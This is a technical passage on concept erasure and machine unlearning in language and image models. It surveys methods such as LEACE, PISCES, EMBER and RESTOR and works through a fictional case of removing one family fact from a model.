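The most exact definition treats a concept as something that a classifier can read from a model's hidden states. It comes from research on attributes such as gender, which companies may want to keep out of automated decisions. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that prevents every linear classifier from reading the concept.

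Let $X$ be the hidden state and $Z$ the label, such as whether a text is about Mara. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss, including the usual losses for training classifiers.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state, or equivalently, when the hidden state $X$ and the class label $Z$ have zero covariance. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, so with a convex loss, replacing every hidden state with its class mean can't raise the average loss. If all the means are equal, this replacement leaves a single point, so the classifier can do no better than a constant answer.

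LEACE makes the means equal with

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean and apply $W$, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Use the projection $P$ to pick out the part that varies with the label.
3. Undo the rescaling with $W^{+}$ and subtract the result from the original hidden state.

Of all the linear maps, with or without an added constant, that achieve linear guardedness, this one changes the hidden states least, as measured by average squared distance.

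Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers. Two texts about Mara produce (3, 2) and (1, −2), and two other texts produce (−3, 0) and (−1, 0). The means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so a linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly by the sign of the first number. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula then simplifies to $r(x_1, x_2) = (x_2/2,\ x_2)$. LEACE replaces the first number, where the means differ, with its best linear prediction from the second.

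| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About Mara | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| About Mara | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Other | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Other | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both groups now have a mean of (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero would also have made the means equal, but the average squared distance from the original points would have been 5 instead of 4.5.

A non-linear classifier can still identify the texts about Mara by squaring the second number, which gives 4 for both of them and 0 for the others. Even a linear rule can sort three of the four texts correctly, using a cut-off at 1 on the second number. The guarantee applies to the loss that a linear classifier minimises in training, and a linear classifier trained on these four points would give them all the same score.

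Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies processed by BERT, an early language model. Afterwards, linear classifiers predicted the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

In another experiment, they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several models, working in order because each edit changes the next layer's input. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model uses parts of speech in nearly everything it writes, so no edit could have removed them without damaging its other abilities.

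### Defending against non-linear readers

Belrose and colleagues doubted that any method could stop every non-linear classifier from detecting an attribute without damaging other information, unless the method's designers knew in detail how the data arose. They pointed out that, in the worst case, a hidden state could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem largely open.

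Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier erasure methods on biographies and on tweets labelled by the writer's dialect. Even after the best of these, non-linear classifiers beat guessing by 8 to 14 percentage points. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. It brought the classifiers' accuracy close to chance, but usually lost some useful information. The loss was smaller in more capable language models, whose hidden states seem to separate gender from profession more cleanly. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss partly reflects what a particular model has learned, rather than a necessary link between the two attributes.

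Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of other information. They train one network to compress the hidden state into a code that is independent of gender, and another to rebuild the hidden state from that code and the person's gender. If the rebuilding is perfect, the code must contain everything in the hidden state except gender. On BERT representations of biographies, a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender fell to about 56%, close to chance, while accuracy on profession stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the best version of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61%.

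The proof by Simai and colleagues assumes that the unwanted attribute is independent of everything else in the text. They accept that if the two are entangled, no method can both erase the attribute perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly. Mara and her husband are entangled in this way, because texts about one will often be about the other.

### Two concepts that occur together

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the loss this entanglement causes when the readers are linear. In its main example, a hospital shares hidden states from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, but tubes and collapsed lungs tend to occur together.

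The argument applies equally to Mara and Tomas. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of texts about Mara that are also about Tomas, and $\pi_0$ the share of all other texts that are about Tomas. Suppose that an operator has erased Mara so thoroughly that a linear classifier can't detect her among texts about Tomas, or among texts that aren't about him. Within each of these groups, texts about Mara then have the same mean as the others. Call the two group means $m_1$ and $m_0$. The mean of all the texts about Mara still differs from the mean of all the other texts by

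$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. If Tomas appears more often in texts about Mara than elsewhere, the first factor isn't zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and a linear classifier can't detect Tomas either. The operator has to erase Tomas too, leave Mara detectable among the texts about him, or accept that his presence is a clue to hers.

A mention of Tomas is a fairly strong clue that a text is about Mara if 60% of the texts about her mention him and only 10% of the others do. Someone who knew only which texts mention Tomas could rank a random text about Mara above a random other text 75% of the time, counting each tie as half a success.

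He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. In all four image models they used, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups that shared the other attribute. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means only within such groups and leaves in place what one attribute reveals about the other. On the X-rays, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost under ordinary LEACE. To use this version on Mara, an operator would also have to label texts for Tomas and decide that information about his presence is worth keeping.

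These methods modify hidden states and, like an output filter, leave the model's weights unchanged. They remove a labelled attribute, a narrower task than removing everything a model knows about Harry Potter.

### Editing sparse features

PISCES, a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, changes the model's weights directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents a recognisable concept, such as guns or Harry Potter.

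The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of vectors that the model stores in its weights. One of these vectors often mixes several concepts, so deleting it would remove too much. PISCES edits the vectors in four steps:

1. Compute which words each feature makes more or less likely.
2. Keep the features whose most affected words mainly concern the target, and have a person review the selection.
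3. Find the stored vectors in which these features are strong.
4. Give the features a negative value in those vectors, rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

The method leaves the other vectors unchanged, because every rebuilt vector contains a small error and the errors add up. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-2B as a share of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | Target concept | Similar topics | Academic subjects |
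|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |

MEMIT, which edits a list of separate facts, removed nearly as much of the target as PISCES did but damaged similar topics much more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also consider MEMIT impractical for broad concepts, since removing the concept of uranium would mean listing and editing every relation that involves it.

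The result for PISCES comes from questions that the model answered in its own words. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) later left PISCES out of its main comparison because it performed poorly on multiple-choice questions. PISCES mainly stops the model from writing the answer, and the model can often still recognise it. The method also works only if the autoencoder has found coherent features for the concept.

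CRISP, a related method, selects features that respond strongly to sample texts about the target but not to neutral texts. It then trains the model to suppress those features on the target texts while preserving them on the neutral ones. Such a feature might respond to "Ilan's mother taught chemistry", because the model's later layers may already encode who the sentence refers to.

### The concept in the word itself

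Most erasure methods change a model's MLP layers, but the model retrieves some information before those layers, when it looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. Tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings that share certain directions. Suslik and colleagues suspected that these embeddings retain part of a concept after other methods have removed it from the later layers, which would make the concept easier to relearn.

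Their method, EMBER, collects 300 sentences about the target from Wikipedia and 300 unrelated ones. It arranges the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences as the columns of a matrix and approximates it as a product:

$$E^\top \approx ZY.$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of that feature in token $t$. For each feature, the method keeps the largest 1% of these amounts and sets the rest to zero, so the feature is present in only a small group of tokens.

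EMBER then looks for features that are much stronger in tokens found only in the target sentences than in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model checks whether the tokens in each group really relate to the target. For the set $F$ of features that pass, the method changes the embedding $e_t$ of each affected token to

$$e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

With $\delta = 1$, this subtracts exactly the part that the factorization assigned to the concept. Larger values often worked better. EMBER edits only tokens that appear in the target sentences but not in the neutral ones.

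Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. Before editing, Gemma-2-2B scored 73.3% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.4%. They then trained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the target to see how much knowledge came back. SNMF in the table is their own method for removing features from the MLP layers.

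| Method | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 37.7% | about 44% | 29.1% | 35% |

The results for RMU on Llama support the idea most clearly. After erasure, the model scored about the same with and without EMBER, but it then recovered 47 points without EMBER and only 25 with it. On Gemma, RMU with EMBER recovered slightly more points than RMU alone, and ended lower only because it had started lower. Accuracy on similar topics improved in every combination, by 8 to 11 points on Gemma and 1 to 4 on Llama.

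The results were worse when the models had to answer in their own words. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised Gemma's accuracy on the target from 2.1% to 10.1%, but also raised its accuracy on similar topics from 41.9% to 69.1%. The researchers had chosen the settings for multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the increase.

### Separating the word from the concept

One control experiment shows that answering questions about the target depends little on the target word alone. Suslik and colleagues replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which removed everything specific to those tokens. Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions about the target correctly, presumably by using the other words in the question and the options. With EMBER alone, which leaves part of each embedding in place, it answered 45.8% correctly.

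EMBER must therefore do more than remove information. Subtracting more than the concept's share may push the token away from the concept. What remains may also mislead the model, for instance by making "Harry" suggest a different Harry.

In one example, the edit separated a word from a concept. After Suslik and colleagues erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still answered correctly about Prince Harry, but it responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for more context. The token "Harry" has many uses outside the novels, so much of its meaning remained. "Hogwarts" has almost no other uses, so removing the concept removes nearly all of that token's meaning.

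The researchers measured this by writing a prompt for each edited token in a context unrelated to the target. Incoherent answers were concentrated among tokens highly specific to the target texts. Models treated with only the other methods, which left their embeddings unchanged, showed the same pattern. EMBER edited at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama, or no more than 0.14% of the vocabulary, which limits the damage.

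But a selected token may not be specific to the concept. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. "Romantic" was among the edited tokens, so it can't have appeared in any of the 300 neutral sentences. With a different random sample, EMBER might not have edited it. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that the selection can include unrelated tokens.

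The method is probably a poor fit for Ilan's mother. So few texts are about her that the embedding of "Mara" is unlikely to contain anything specific to her. The researchers also suggest that very narrow concepts may be the wrong ones to edit through embeddings. The edits affect only English tokens, so questions in other languages could bypass them.

### Erased concepts in image generators

Image generators make it easy to see the difference between a name and a concept. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities and brand logos. Some prompts named the concept, and others only described it, such as one that described a dog as a "loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". A classifier then checked whether the image contained the concept.

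The table gives the results for objects. ESD, UCE and MACE change how the generator responds to the target object's name, so that it produces something unrelated. The last two columns show how often the generator still produced other objects when a prompt named them.

| Model | Erased object, named | Erased object, long description | Random other objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
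| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE almost completely removes an object when the prompt names it, but the object still appears in nearly a third of the images generated from a long description. It also makes the generator noticeably worse at drawing similar objects, such as motorbikes when the removed concept is "bicycle".

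Some of EMMA's other results are less informative about descriptions. The unmodified generator produced the right celebrity from a long description less than 8% of the time, so an edited generator that also fails hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. Given long descriptions of sexual, violent and other unsafe content, the generator avoided the unwanted material in 65.5% of images after MACE, compared with 60.6% before any erasure.

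A close synonym can be enough to bring back an erased concept. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, adapted ESD to Janus-Pro, an image generator built on a language model. After they erased "nudity", prompts with the word "naked" still produced it. They concluded that a single word can't represent a whole concept, and had several language models write varied prompts to train a new method. Researchers use the same remedy against rewording in text, and it means that the concept is again defined by a collection of examples.

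### Deciding what belongs to a concept

For the same amount of work, a concept target covers far more than a list of facts. It suits a request to make a children's chatbot forget about guns, or Mara's request that a model forget her altogether. The experiments on triples are encouraging here, because the models forgot many facts that the generated lists had missed. But Ilan asked for much less, and erasing his mother as a concept would also make the model forget her career, her marriage and who Noor's mother is.

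Naming a concept also doesn't specify what it covers. ELM, CRISP and EMBER all learn the target from sample texts, and LEACE needs labelled examples. Whoever chooses these samples decides, often without noticing, whether the concept includes borderline cases such as romantic films.

The tests don't settle the boundary either. To check for unwanted damage after erasing Harry Potter, Suslik and colleagues asked about other fantasy novels, which are clearly outside the target. Facts that belong to both the target and something else, such as which actor played Harry Potter, are harder to classify. A model that can't name the actor has forgotten successfully if the test's writers count the question as one about Harry Potter, but has lost knowledge it should have kept if they count it as one about the actor.

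The fact of Mara's marriage raises the same problem for an operator, because Tomas may want the model to keep it. The operator can't tell from her name or from a feature inside the model whether the fact should stay, so they have to decide and add that fact to the forget set or the retain set.

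## Stating the target as a required result

Forget sets and retain sets specify how to change a model. An operator can instead specify what must be true of the model afterwards and use whatever examples achieve that. The operator would still have to decide whether the model should be able to report Mara's marriage, but that decision would no longer depend on which set the fact goes into.

### Two standards of success

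Under the retraining standard, unlearning succeeds if the updated model matches a model trained without the listed data. If $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the rest, *KUDA* (2026) expresses the goal as

$$M_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx M_{D_r}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } (x, y) \in D,$$

where $M_{\theta'}$ is the unlearned model and $M_{D_r}$ is a model trained on $D_r$ alone. Researchers often call retraining the gold standard, though *Nullify* (2026) notes that it requires the complete training data. In practice, they check for a match in small experiments, such as those on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that even two models trained on the same data can give significantly different answers, so the match can only be statistical.

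The non-recoverability standard ignores how the model came about. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can obtain the target from the model by any of a stated set of routes. A route could be a reworded question, a series of questions whose answers imply the target, or further training on related facts. If $R$ is the set of routes and $t$ is the target, the condition is

$$P(\text{route } r \text{ yields } t) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

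How strict a required result is depends mostly on the routes it covers. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a mild version, in which the model's output should differ from the unwanted answer on the forget prompts and on unseen paraphrases of them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, uses a much stricter test for whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Its 2024 opinion on AI models requires the likelihood of getting the data out to be insignificant, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

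### Neither standard implies the other

A model can meet the retraining standard and still reveal the target. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, so retraining without such images would produce the same model. But people had shared their own photographs of the character, for example from Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces something very like him.

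The same can happen with private facts. In another of their examples, a developer deletes one person's records and retrains the model, which still learns from the records of similar people. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model infers something about the person's health. In Ilan's simpler case, a model retrained without any sentence about his mother could still learn who his father is and whom his father married. Deleting exact wording has the same weakness. The retrained models of Liu and colleagues reproduced some deleted passages, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same after removing 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data.

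Conversely, suppose a model learned about Ilan's family from a long biography, and an operator trained it to refuse every question about his mother. If no route on the list gets past the refusal, the model meets the non-recoverability standard. It may still describe the family's town in the biographer's phrases and repeat the biographer's mistakes, which a model that had never seen the book would not do. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a related problem with methods that intervene only while the model is running. These methods may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation intact.

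Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained most of their lost accuracy on this second group. Such a model might pass if questions are the only route allowed, but it fails if further training is also allowed.

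### Who wants which standard

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. The retraining standard tests for removal, and the non-recoverability standard tests for suppression.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that removal may be enough for people who object to a company using their data without consent, even if the model can still infer things about them from data the company used lawfully. Many machine learning researchers interpret Europe's right to erasure as covering trained models, although lawyers still debate this. If a law explicitly required a company to remove training data, suppressing the model's output would probably not satisfy it.

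Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, argue that deletion should give people control, which demands less than confidentiality. After Alice deletes her data, a company's system should no longer depend on it, except through its effects on other people. If Bob has copied Alice's posts on a public bulletin board, his copies can stay. A confidentiality rule would require that nobody could tell whether Alice had ever used the board, so she could never have posted in public. On this view, Ilan could have his own letters deleted but not a cousin's account of the family.

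Suppression suits people who fear what the model will tell others. The name is equally useful to Ilan's stalker whichever document it came from. Bogen and colleagues think that in many cases the parties really want suppression. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Removing documents may do little for safety, because a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry course.

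Each goal also has a practical drawback. A filter that blocks Mara's name has to contain it, so suppression can require someone to keep the information Ilan wants gone. Removal requires a list of documents, and it can be unclear what belongs on it. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers family photographs, or those with the person in the background. The retraining standard doesn't settle this, because it defines success only after somebody has chosen $D_f$.

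### Returning to what the model would have known

Sometimes training on the unwanted documents has replaced a model's true knowledge with false knowledge. A refusal then hides the false answer without bringing back the true one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning can restore the true knowledge. Starting from 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, they had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages that gave false versions of some of these facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They mixed in true facts about other subjects and trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the mixture. In one version, the model's accuracy on the original facts fell from 65.8% to 45.7%.

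They then used the same passages as a forget set, without giving the methods any of the true facts. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tried a method called KL, which pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from what they were before unlearning. The table covers facts that the model got right at first but got wrong after training on the passages.

| Method | True answer returned | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
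|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent usually replaced one wrong answer with another. If the test checked only whether the model had dropped its original wrong answer, gradient ascent would score 88%, close to NPO's 94%.

KL brought overall accuracy to 57.7% when the forget set included only the false facts, and to 42.0% when it also included the true facts around them. NPO did slightly better with the full passages. The model recovered facts of a kind it had originally known well, such as citizenship, more often than causes of death or awards.

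In a harder test, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in encyclopedia passages with those of five of the famous people, so that a passage about someone called John might now be about Mandela. Accuracy on these people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

Even the good results probably overstate how well unlearning works after ordinary training. The researchers used LoRA both to teach the false facts and to unlearn them, so the original weights never changed. There is also no earlier answer to restore for Ilan, because a model that had never read about his family would not know who his mother was.

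### Answering as if the facts were unknown

It isn't obvious how a language model should answer questions about someone it has never read about. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, derive an answer from a causal model of how text comes about. In their example, the text "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" continues with "Rantzau". The facts of Wattenbach's life as a German historian influence both the opening, which gives his year of birth, and the continuation, so they are a confounder, or common cause, of the two.

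Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the continuation and $E$ the facts about the person. To cancel the influence of $E$, one imagines many worlds in which Wattenbach led a different life, and averages the predictions:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_e P(Y \mid X = x, E = e)\, P(E = e).$$

The term $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets the text to $x$ by hand, so the text is no longer evidence of which facts are true.

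A real model has learned about only one world, so the method borrows facts from other people:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name with someone else's and prompt the original model to continue with that person's facts.
2. Change the name back wherever it appears in the output.
3. Repeat this with 20 names, average the predictions, and train a new copy of the model to match the average.

Eldan and Russinovich's method for Harry Potter is roughly the special case with a single replacement.

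Suppose the model completes "Ilan's mother is" for 20 substitutes, each time giving a 90% probability to that person's mother and 10% to "not known". After averaging, each mother's name has 4.5%, but "not known" still has 10% and becomes the most likely answer. This fits what Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed. On lesser-known people from Wikipedia, their model answered more than 90% of the questions by indicating that the information was unavailable, although nobody had trained it on refusals.

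The retraining standard can require a different result. On TOFU, averaging over many names made the model's probabilities flatter than those of a retrained model, whose probabilities tended to concentrate on particular answers. Using a single replacement name matched the retrained model better. An operator may therefore have to choose between a model whose answers show that it lacks the information and one that guesses as a retrained model would.

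The causal account fits sentences that begin with the person, as most sentences on a Wikipedia page do. It fits less well when the name comes last, as in "Mara is the mother of Ilan", because the name then helps determine the text before it. The researchers add a correction for such cases. The method also treats all the listed facts about a person as one unit, so it would hide Ilan's father and sister together with his mother.

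### Checking what the model knew beforehand

Ilan can list facts about himself, but he can't see which of them the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* measured the effect of guessing wrong. The researchers chose 20 fictitious authors from TOFU and divided 15 questions about each into three equal groups. The model had learned the answers to the first two groups but not the third. The researchers ran gradient ascent with one of the learned groups as the forget set, then again with the third group added. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

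| Forget set | Requested facts | Omitted facts about the same authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Learned facts only | 31.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Learned and never-learned facts | 29.2% | 38.2% | 41.2% |

The model forgot the omitted facts barely more than facts about other authors, so their decline was general damage, and forgetting some facts about a person did not spread to the rest. Trying to remove facts the model had never learned did most of its damage elsewhere. There is no stored answer to weaken in that case, so the update interferes with the model's general ability to answer questions.

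The paper's remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for everything about a named person, asks follow-up questions, and drops any claim that the model doesn't repeat consistently. False claims that the model repeats consistently stay in the forget set, since users would see them too. In a test with gradient ascent, CONFS left the probability of correct answers about other authors at 62%, compared with 33% for the benchmark's own forget set, though it removed slightly less of the target. About 54% of the entries CONFS selected were still facts that the model had never learned, compared with 68% and 91% for two other methods that worked without the training data.

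If Ilan's model never learned that Mara is Noor's mother, nobody can get from Noor to Mara by questioning it, and including an entry about Noor's mother in the forget set would only cause damage. The same required result can therefore need different forget sets in different models.

### Facts that the user supplies

Ilan may later ask the same model to write a birthday card for his mother, Mara. A model retrained without her name could still use it, because it is in his message. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearned models often fail to use a removed fact even when the prompt supplies it. The paper applied six unlearning methods to two models that had learned about the fictional authors in TOFU, then put the removed answer in the prompt along with the question.

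In Gemma-2B-IT, every method lowered the score by at least 15.5%, and RMU, gradient ascent and GradDiff reduced it to nearly zero. One prompt contained a question about how an author worked memories of Kuwait into his French writing, along with a passage describing how he did it. The RMU model answered by repeating the syllable "den".

Peng and colleagues suggest adding a third term to the forget and retain losses. The new term keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model whenever the prompt contains the removed fact. Across three methods, this raised the average score on such prompts from 0.54 to 0.98 in Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 in Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect. When the prompt did not contain the fact, scores changed by only about two or three percentage points.

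This is the right behaviour for harmless but protected content, the only use Peng and colleagues propose for it. A developer may want the opposite for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues warn that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt, and that the model may then reason as if it had never forgotten it. Ilan's request falls between these cases. He wants the model to use his mother's name when he types it, but the same ability helps a neighbour who types that Tomas is Ilan's father and asks who Ilan's mother is.

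### A full specification for Ilan

The operator can now write down what Ilan's request requires of the finished model.

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Mara is Ilan's mother |
| Wordings | Any open question in English or French that asks for this fact, including reversed questions |
| Access | A chat of up to 20 questions, without the model's weights |
| Background facts | Ilan's name, and the rules that a father's wife is his children's mother and that siblings share a mother |
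| Reasoning steps | One, meaning one use of a rule to combine two of the model's answers |
| Acceptable probability | At most 5% that the questioner's single guess at the missing name is right |
| Facts that must survive | Mara is Tomas's wife, and Mara is Noor's mother |
| Supplied facts | If the user states the proposition, the model should use it |

The wordings leave out multiple-choice questions because a blind guess among four options would be right too often. The number of guesses allowed also matters, because few people would consider their address deleted if someone could reliably narrow it down to a handful of candidates. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) counts a deletion as failed if the answer appears anywhere in a fixed-length list of candidates.

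The acceptable probability also deals with exceptions to the family rules, such as stepmothers. If a father's wife is the child's mother in 85% of families, the two facts about Tomas let the questioner guess his mother correctly about 85% of the time. That is far above the acceptable 5%, so the operator still has to prevent the inference. The EDPB's word "insignificant" doesn't specify an acceptable probability.

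These entries determine which facts must be removed besides the target, and changing one or two of them changes the result. Here, Mara's marriage and Noor's parentage must be kept, so to break both supporting sets, the operator has to remove the facts that Tomas is Ilan's father and that Noor is Ilan's sister. Both must be removed in every wording, or a question about Tomas's children would recover one of them.

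| Change | Facts that must go |
|---|---|
| None | Ilan's mother, Ilan's father, Ilan's sister |
| No reasoning steps | Ilan's mother |
| Ilan's father and sister must survive, but Mara's marriage and Noor's mother need not | Ilan's mother, Tomas's wife, Noor's mother |
| The questioner already knows who Ilan's father is | No choice works |
| The questioner knows the father, and Mara's marriage need not survive | Ilan's mother, Tomas's wife, Ilan's sister |

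No deletion can satisfy the fourth row, because the questioner needs only the name of Tomas's wife, which the model has to keep. An operator working from a forget set and a retain set might discover this conflict only when someone found Ilan's mother. Stating the required result reveals the conflict before any training, so the operator can ask Ilan and Tomas which of them should give way.

The acceptable probability matters most when evidence is spread over many weak cues. If the questioner may combine all thirty cues that linked Mara to Ilan, lowering the acceptable probability from 5% to 1% means the operator has to remove 17 cues instead of 15.

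### Whether the list has only moved

An obvious objection is that nobody can apply the table to a model directly. The operator has to write test questions, and those are another list. *K-Bench* similarly criticizes unlearning methods that change a model's weights for assuming that a set of held-out questions is enough to show what the model still knows. If the operator keeps adjusting the model until it passes a fixed set of questions, those questions have effectively become part of the forget set.

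The table also covers questions that nobody has thought of yet. If a user asks "Who is the mother of Noor's brother?" and the model answers with Mara's name, the model has failed, even if the question was not in the test, because the answer takes one permitted step. If the target were only a list of questions, this answer would count as a failure only if the question were on the list.

The operator can also create new tests from the specification instead of reusing old ones. People who know only the permitted background facts could each question the model and then guess. If 59 independent attempts all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that such questioners succeed less than 5% of the time. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 attempts, all failed. The operator would still learn little about a stalker who is more persistent or better informed than the people in the test.

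The objection is right about the background facts and the facts that must survive. Somebody still has to list both. Logic doesn't determine what Ilan's neighbours know, and the facts worth keeping include nearly everything else in the model, which, as Peleg and colleagues point out, nobody can list. Ilan's table omits the fact that Mara taught chemistry, so a method that erased it from the model would still pass.
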